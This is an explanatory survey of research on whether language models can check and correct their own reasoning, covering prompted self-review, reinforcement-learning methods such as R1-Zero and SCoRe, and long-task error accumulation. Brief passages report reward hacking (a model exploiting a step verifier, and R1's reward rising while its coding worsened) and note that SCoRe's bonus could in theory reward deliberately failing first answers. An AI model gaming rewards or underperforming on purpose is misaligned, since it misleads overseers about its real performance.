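The researchers tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion, mostly on 200 to 400 questions per task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, reviewing answers raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score by 14.5 points, but less than one point of that came from changing one readable answer to another. Gemma gained 4 points, all from formatting.

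Formatting can also reverse the apparent effect of reviewing. With prompts that often led to cut-off answers, reviewing lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 6.8 points. With better prompts and more space for answers, reviewing raised the score by 1 point. In both cases, nearly all of the change came from answers becoming readable or unreadable.

A model that makes an unreadable answer readable might also change the answer, so Chen and colleagues kept the original reasoning and forced the model to end it with a validly formatted answer. On the eight model and task combinations where unreadable answers were most common, this typically removed about 70% of the gap between the total change and the change in readable answers. For two of the models, about 5 points of improvement on MMLU remained unexplained.

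They also tried a published method that asks a model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise update it. The method had raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 74.9% to 77.1%, but it lowered the score of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 89.5% to 85.5%. The score fell partly because the method marks the final answer with a double hash sign, which Qwen also uses for headings.

Apart from formatting, the effect of reviewing depends on the model. The two smallest models changed many of their readable answers, usually for the worse. Models with 4 billion parameters or more changed hardly any on most tasks outside programming. Trivia questions were an exception, where reviewing gave the 4-billion-parameter model a real gain of about 3 points.

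These are small models, and Chen and colleagues ran the Qwen and Gemma models with their reasoning mode switched off. They also tried two much larger models and found no net gain when comparing only readable answers, but four of the five tests on those models had too many unreadable answers to pass the study's quality check. They didn't reanalyse the 2023 transcripts, so their results can't show how much of the decline in 2023 came from formatting.

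Asking a model to review its work on reasoning problems hasn't reliably made it more accurate when the model had no special training in checking and the request added no new information. Results from trained verifiers suggest that this is a limit of prompting more than of the network. Researchers therefore began training models to check their own solutions, often by reinforcement learning.

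## 2024 to 2025: training models to check their work by reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, but kept most of its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well, and published its parameters and an account of its training. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American high school students, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, o1 scored 79.2% and R1 scored 79.8%.

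Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that training a model to check its work didn't take a new kind of network. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter transformer trained to predict text, and left its design unchanged. The clearest evidence comes from an experimental version called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate.

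### How R1-Zero learned

In each round of training, the model receives a problem, with an instruction to reason before answering, and writes 16 separate attempts. A program marks each attempt by comparing the final answer with an answer key or, for programming problems, by running the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. Attempts also earn a reward for using the right format, which cancels out if every attempt earns it.

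The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

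Training then changes the parameters to make the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. To limit these changes, the algorithm stops moving an attempt's probability further once it is far enough from its value when the model wrote the attempt. The algorithm also penalizes differences between the model and a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

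A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts succeed. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The formula has no term for checking. If the model writes 824, subtracts, finds the error and ends with 834, every token in that attempt gets the same advantage, including the ones that made the slip. Lucky answers also earn the full reward, so the method needs many attempts to separate useful habits from accidents. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, assuming rented chips and excluding the cost of building V3-Base.

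### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its score on the hardest problems in MATH rose from about 55% to about 90%. Some of those problems, or discussions of them, might have been in V3-Base's training text despite DeepSeek's attempts to remove them. That can't explain the finished R1's results on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems on that exam, and o1 solved 80%.

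R1-Zero's answers also grew to thousands of tokens, though DeepSeek didn't reward length. Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a common version of the algorithm can unintentionally make answers longer. It spreads each attempt's penalty over its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000. Some of the extra length in training runs that use this version may be rambling.

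DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. The increase may partly reflect longer answers, which contain more of most words, and people write "but" for many reasons. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, so the model may have started to reconsider more once it could write longer answers.

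The best-known example is what DeepSeek called an "aha moment". An intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The example shows a model reconsidering its work without being asked, which GPT-2 never did, but it doesn't show the model catching a mistake, because the algebra DeepSeek printed before the interruption is correct.

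### What the network's size contributed

DeepSeek also tried two methods people had suspected were behind o1. One was to reward individual steps using a verifier like the one Lightman and colleagues had built. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. The other was a tree search through partial solutions, but there were far too many possible continuations to explore. Chollet had guessed that o3 used this kind of search. R1 matched o1's scores without such a search, though OpenAI may still have used one.

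Network size still mattered. DeepSeek's first experiments used networks with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Networks with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Earlier training mattered too. A 7-billion-parameter network that Alibaba had specialised in maths scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, while the ordinary chat version scored 7.9%.

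A small model can also learn to check its work by imitating a large one, which researchers call distillation. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 examples produced with R1, without reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. In 2022, models of that size had done worse when they wrote out their steps. Size therefore seems to have mattered much more for discovering this way of working than for using it.

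### Teaching a model to revise its answers

We can't tell from R1-Zero's scores how much it improved by catching mistakes and how much by making fewer of them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer 500 problems from MATH, then told it there might be an error and asked for a revision, without saying whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, much as Huang and colleagues would have expected. The model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

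The researchers first collected successful revisions and trained the model to imitate them, but its accuracy still fell when it reviewed its answers, from 55.4% to 41.2%. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right stopped the decline, but the model then corrected very little, and its accuracy rose only from 53.6% to 54.0%.

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons for this. First, the examples contained mistakes the model made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. Second, the model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then not changing it. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts solves the first problem but not the second. When they rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow.

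Their solution, called SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards the second answer while holding the first close to what the original model would have written, so that the model has to practise revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

If α is 2, a second answer that repairs a wrong one earns 1 + 2 = 3. One that leaves a right answer right earns 1, and one that spoils a right answer earns −2. (Over both answers, a repair earns more than being right twice, so in theory a model could profit by failing on purpose. First answers got better, so this apparently didn't happen.)

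After this training, the model's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% when it reviewed its answers. In one problem, it had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On review, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

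Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, reviewing raised it by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model had fewer wrong answers left to correct, but it fixed only about one in seven of them.

Kumar and colleagues also tried rewarding single answers, as DeepSeek later did on a much larger scale. The model's score on first answers rose to 61.8%, but fell to 59.4% after it reviewed them. A model can evidently get much better at maths through reinforcement learning and still make its answers worse when asked to review them.

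### Planted mistakes and natural ones

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a model could learn to correct itself from program-generated mistakes instead. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, borrowed this idea from self-driving cars. A car trained only on perfect driving doesn't learn how to return to the middle of the lane, so engineers show it views from the wrong position and train it to steer back.

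Researchers trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the examples, a program inserted one to four errors into a correct solution. One example gives the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 as 106,252, followed by a line marking the mistake and another giving the correct sum, 96,252. The models learned to produce the line marking the mistake and the correction, but not the error.

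The models learned to catch planted errors very well. Wu and colleagues also tested them on natural errors, which the same base models had made after training only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Google's Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original error, sometimes right after flagging a mistake. The extra training raised overall accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it raised two models' scores by about 10 points and had no effect on the third's.

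The planted errors weren't unrealistic, at least on multiplication. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and had their program generate 10,000 planted ones for the same step. For at least 95% of the natural errors, the program produced exactly the same wrong line. (They didn't report this check for Sudoku, which had the worst result.)

The conflict account of error detection may explain why a network could catch an error planted by a program more easily than an identical error of its own. When a program plants 106,252, the network's own calculation probably still gives 96,252, and it can learn to detect the mismatch. When the network makes the mistake itself, its calculation agrees with what it wrote. This is my reading of why Qwen repeated its errors, though it fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the model still gave the wrong step the highest probability.

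Wu and colleagues conclude that a model has to practise on the mistakes it actually makes, as it does in reinforcement learning. They infer this from the failure of the alternative, since they didn't run any reinforcement learning. Distillation complicates their conclusion, because DeepSeek's small models improved enormously by imitating R1's reasoning. Wu and colleagues allow that imitation might work if the examples carry much richer information. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also report an exception in *Step Back to Leap Forward*. They trained small models to give up on dead ends in Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and accuracy rose by 30 to 40% without reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues reply that those models mainly learned a standard search procedure for the game.

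*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) describes a method that first trains a model to prefer a correct next step over an incorrect one. The method then shows the model a solution that has just gone wrong and trains it to prefer flagging and fixing the error over continuing. The examples come from a fixed collection, so the model doesn't practise on new mistakes. Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the average gain was 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, or slightly more when GPT-4o supplied explanations of the errors.

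The same experiments included two rival methods that caught more mistakes but produced fewer correct answers. On Llama 3.1, they flagged 50% and 55% of incorrect steps, compared with 33% for the new method. But the rival methods scored about 49% on MATH, below Llama's 50.4% before any of this training, while the new method scored 51.0%. As with SCoRe, leaving correct work alone seems to matter a great deal.

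A model can also notice a mistake without fixing it. In one problem, a custodian spends 15 minutes cleaning each of 80 classrooms over five eight-hour days, and the model must calculate the share of working time spent cleaning. Before training, the model divided the 20 hours of cleaning by a single eight-hour day and got 250%. It wrote that this was impossible, then repeated the same calculation. After training, it made the same error and twice identified the wrong step as the cause before it included the other four days and got 50%.

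### Whether training creates the ability or brings it out

DeepSeek wrote that reflection and checking emerged during training. In 2017 Constantin had objected to a network that learned from examples of correct reasoning. R1-Zero comes closer to meeting her standard, because DeepSeek gave it only problems and a way of marking answers. But V3-Base had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier training let V3-Base produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

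Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied which habits a model needs before reinforcement learning. Two of them are verification, which *Critique-GRPO* (2025) defines as systematically checking intermediate results, and backtracking, which it defines as recognising an error or dead end and changing approach. Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. Qwen already showed these habits and improved dramatically, while Llama mostly lacked them and improved much less. When the researchers trained Llama on text selected to contain the habits before training it on Countdown, it improved about as much as Qwen. This is good evidence that the habits help cause the improvement, at least in Countdown.

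Zichen Liu and colleagues also found self-reflection in V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. So the model already wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning, which made the habit much more common. DeepSeek's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter maths network shows that a model can acquire the habit without copying o1, because Alibaba released that network a month before o1 came out.

Yue and colleagues (2025) took this further and asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve any problems that it couldn't solve before. They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

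pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 2% chance of solving it in one attempt (pass@1) and a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

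Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%, but the expected share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and usually found at least one with valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and found that by this measure the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts.

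A bigger problem with using pass@k to judge self-checking is that the model doesn't have to pick out the correct attempt itself. A base model that gets a problem right five times in 256 may have no way to tell which five. If training makes the model give the right answer on its first attempt, it no longer needs an answer key to select that answer, even if it could already produce every step of the solution. R1 still has some gap between single and repeated attempts, with a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% on the 2024 AIME.

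Others replied that the training runs had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. They reported that it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do with an ordinary base model.

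The algorithm makes it hard, but not impossible, for a model to learn something entirely new. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and without one the model learns nothing from that group. Practice on easier problems can raise those odds until the model starts to solve the harder problem too. This is unlikely to happen in a short training run on one type of problem.

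Venhoff and colleagues (2025) proposed that base models can already reason and that training teaches them when to do it. They identified patterns of internal activity linked to particular reasoning steps, such as backtracking, and activated these patterns in a base model at suitable moments. In the best case, this recovered most of the reasoning model's advantage on maths tests without changing any parameters. But the method needed a reasoning model to choose the moments, and knowing when to doubt an answer is a large part of what Constantin meant by effortful attention.

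The evidence so far favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens habits that models already learned from next-token prediction, though long and varied training may also build new skills out of them. None of these experiments found a kind of checking that base models never show. Defenders of scaling are therefore partly right, because these habits came from ordinary pretraining, but it took reinforcement learning to make models use them reliably.

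### Reflections that confirm the first answer

A model that writes "let me check" may not be checking anything. Kang and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. This later reflection mostly confirmed the answer and rarely changed it. They also trained models on solutions containing different amounts of reflection. Training on more reflection mainly improved the models' first answers and did little to help them correct wrong ones.

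Even a perfect checker would confirm a model's first answer 90% of the time if that answer were right 90% of the time. Kang and colleagues also looked only at what comes after a complete answer, so they didn't count cases where a model abandons a bad approach halfway through. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models often recover when someone inserts an error into their working. Still, the finding on training suggests that much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from making fewer mistakes, and that counting words like "wait" overstates how many mistakes they catch.

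### Tasks without an answer key

R1-Zero's training depended on a reward that was hard to game. Maths and programming suit this training because a program can mark the answers, while ratings of chatbot text depend on people's taste, as Science News points out. When DeepSeek used a second network to judge how helpful an answer was, R1's training reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage of training. For tasks that couldn't be marked reliably, it relied on human-written examples, and in 2025 it still considered reinforcement learning on them an open problem.

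Habits learned on maths and code may still help elsewhere. R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot built from the same base network, in every subject of the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, including the humanities. But its score on short factual questions in Chinese was lower, at 63.7% compared with V3's 68.0%. On a test of open-ended answers, R1 beat V3 by 87.6% to 70.0%, but most of its gains came after DeepSeek added general writing examples and rewards for pleasing people. An earlier version trained mainly on reasoning scored 55.8%. The self-correction experiments add little to this evidence. SCoRe's improvement carried over from one set of programming problems to another, where reviewing raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, and the 2026 method helped with unfamiliar maths and science problems.

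The errors that Constantin found in GPT-2's writing, such as the single horn that became four in the unicorn story, could not have been caught by a program that checks answers against a key. A model that had learned to reread its work might detect them, but these experiments don't test that. In 2025, reasoning models also failed at long puzzles, even though a short program can check the solutions.

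## 2025: how errors accumulate over thousands of steps

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and one mistake can make everything after it wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that every model that writes one token at a time is doomed for this reason. Experiments in 2025 confirmed that models that handle short tasks easily fail at long ones, though for reasons that only partly match his argument.

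### LeCun's argument

LeCun supposes that every token has some probability e of taking the answer off all the paths that lead to a correct one. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance. Halving e only doubles the length an answer can reach with the same chance of being correct. In posts reproduced by the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), LeCun granted that training can make e smaller but said it can't eliminate the problem. He thought a solution would need models that aren't autoregressive.

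Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions the assumptions. The formula treats errors as independent, so the chance of a mistake is the same whatever the model has already written. It also treats them as irreversible. If the model instead catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e × (1 − r))^n

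With r at 99%, the same 1,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth after a mistake. One defender of the argument thought a model could learn this only from a vast collection of its own mistakes with corrections written by people, which nobody would ever produce. Reinforcement learning has since made most of that work unnecessary, because the model makes its mistakes during training and a program marks the results. But models may still fix few of their mistakes. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash fixed only about one in seven of its wrong answers on review.

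*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, provided early evidence for LeCun's side. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues cite it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for the finding that a model's chance of getting everything right falls exponentially as a task gets longer. They also cite it on multiplying large numbers, which transformers are notoriously bad at. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit multiplications, before any carrying or adding. A model that gets each one right 95% of the time gets all 16 right 44% of the time.

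### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a failure that looked much like the one LeCun had predicted. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
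| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of N blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

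"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary chatbot, V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked each list of moves, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

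On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, so their training had raised the size at which models failed. But beyond a certain size, every model scored close to zero, and extra attempts didn't help.

In its written reasoning, Claude often found the right solution to easy puzzles early, then kept exploring wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it usually tried wrong solutions before finding the right one, so it could recover from early mistakes. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong answer and never corrected it.

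The models also reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most were far below their token limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning scales. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish. Training may offer a simpler explanation. In DeepSeek's published method, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so it isn't trained to keep working on puzzles far beyond its ability.

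In the most quoted result, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it, on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following a method should take much less work than discovering one.

The algorithms they supplied weren't easy to follow, however. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is recursive. To move ten disks, the model must move nine out of the way, then move the largest, then move the nine back on top. Moving the nine means moving eight, and so on, so the model has to keep track of many unfinished instructions at once. The model had probably also seen this algorithm in training. In the Checker Jumping algorithm, the model tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so it still has to search for the solution itself.

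The failures don't fit LeCun's formula very well either. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If the risk were the same at every move, it would be about 2.5% per move, and Claude would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks less than half the time, but it solved that puzzle nearly every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

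Length alone doesn't explain the differences between puzzles. Claude went wrong after about four moves of the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of it. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that what a model can learn depends on how fast the solution grows, how many actions are possible, and how local each move's effect is.

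### Objections to the Apple experiments

According to *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025), critics including Alex Lawsen and Sheraz Khan argued that the models had failed to carry out a solution under restrictive conditions, which is different from being unable to reason.

Output limits, which some critics blamed for the collapse, explain only some of the failures on the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. The prompt also told models to write out complete lists of moves while exploring solutions, so even 12 disks could be too many. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes at most 255 moves, and the first mistakes came long before the end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning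 of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a later test on Tower of Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens, in which no answer was cut off.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs of people across. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases too, but replied that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

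The scoring was also severe. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete all 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues answered a related complaint, that models pick tokens partly at random and so are bound to pick a bad one eventually. When they made R1 always choose its most likely token, its score fell from 18.2% to nearly zero with eight disks and from 44.1% to nearly zero with four blocks. Random choice therefore doesn't explain the failures, but a model that always picks its most likely token can still make occasional mistakes. The short puzzles are a better answer to the objection that occasional mistakes add up, because a model with 99.9% accuracy would solve an 11-move puzzle 99% of the time.

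Critics also asked why the models weren't allowed to write a program to solve the puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues compared this to letting students use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the aim is to measure how reliably a model works through steps, but less convincing if the aim is to test understanding. A few lines of code solve Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and a person who understands the puzzle might still slip while writing out the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks.

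After these corrections, the experiments still show that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long sequences of simple moves, and at some short ones. They don't show that this limit is permanent, or whether the models failed because they lacked a correct method or because they made mistakes in carrying it out.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did separate the two. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words, and asked it to keep a running total as they named the words. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57, and it falls to −39 after "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32). The model doesn't have to plan anything or know anything that isn't in the prompt.

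They began by turning LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy on each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99%, 6,931. A gain of less than one percentage point can therefore make the feasible task ten times longer while barely changing scores on short tests.

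The same arithmetic made LeCun pessimistic. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine errors in ten, which might be very hard. Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that scaling laws make it intractable to raise reliability to the standards of science. If errors per step fell as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues' loss curve, doubling the length of a task would take about a million times as much computing power.

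Larger models did noticeably better, at least at keeping running totals. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, telling them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking. Even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers separately, but had trouble doing both while also keeping track of the total.

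The models' accuracy also fell over successive turns, contrary to the assumption that errors are independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect when the history was flawless, but they made more new mistakes as the share of mistakes in the history rose.

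Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that making the models larger didn't remove it. They think it follows from next-token prediction. In a text full of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum, so a model that predicts better may write one more often. Scaling can therefore reduce reliability in this way, even though larger models make fewer mistakes to begin with.

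With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 no longer had this problem. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained it to get the right result rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. But the software also deletes a reasoning model's reasoning from earlier turns, so it reasons about each turn afresh, and its new reasoning didn't refer to its previous answers. It seems to have avoided the effect of its mistakes by ignoring them rather than by detecting them.

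Two further experiments support that reading. When the researchers showed an ordinary Gemma model only its most recent turns, it could keep going for longer without new training. When they told models to check the previous total before continuing, Gemma did better at first but soon filled its context window with checks. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

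Self-conditioning may also affect more practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures by AI agents and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which of an agent's steps was wrong.

They then gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek's V3 couldn't handle more than six words. With it, R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. We can't tell from the score whether GPT-5 made so few errors or repaired most of them, and OpenAI hasn't published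 enough about the model to separate the effects of size and training.

A fixed number of layers can in principle add up a list of any length, so a future model might learn to do this task without writing out its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists think take more sequential work to multiply. Even the largest models couldn't multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply much longer chains with it.

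### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues instead used an unmodified model, GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small OpenAI model without reasoning training, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. That takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model with 99% accuracy per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand.

Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. No call includes the full history, so old mistakes can't make new ones more likely. *LEAD* (2026), which uses Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, calls this atomic decomposition.

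Even when the task is split up, one wrong position would spoil every later call. MAKER therefore samples each move several times and accepts an answer only when it is k votes ahead of any other. If k is 3 and the votes go right, right, wrong, right, right, the correct move wins by four votes to one.

To calculate how well this works, Meyerson and colleagues assume that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, the correct answer wins with probability

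P(step) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The formula follows from pairing each sequence of votes that the correct answer wins with its mirror image, which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes, so the sequence that the correct answer wins is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image.

If each vote is 99% accurate, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds to 99³ to 1, or about one error in 970,000 moves. Over 1,048,575 moves we would expect slightly more than one error, and the chance of having none is about 34%. A lead of four gives about one error in 96 million moves and a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Each vote added to the required lead multiplies the odds by 99, so a task a hundred times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger.

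GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than this, with an error rate of around one in 1,000, so a lead of three votes was enough. In a run of more than three million calls, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate per move of the models tested, but for this task it would have cost more than taking many votes from the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini.

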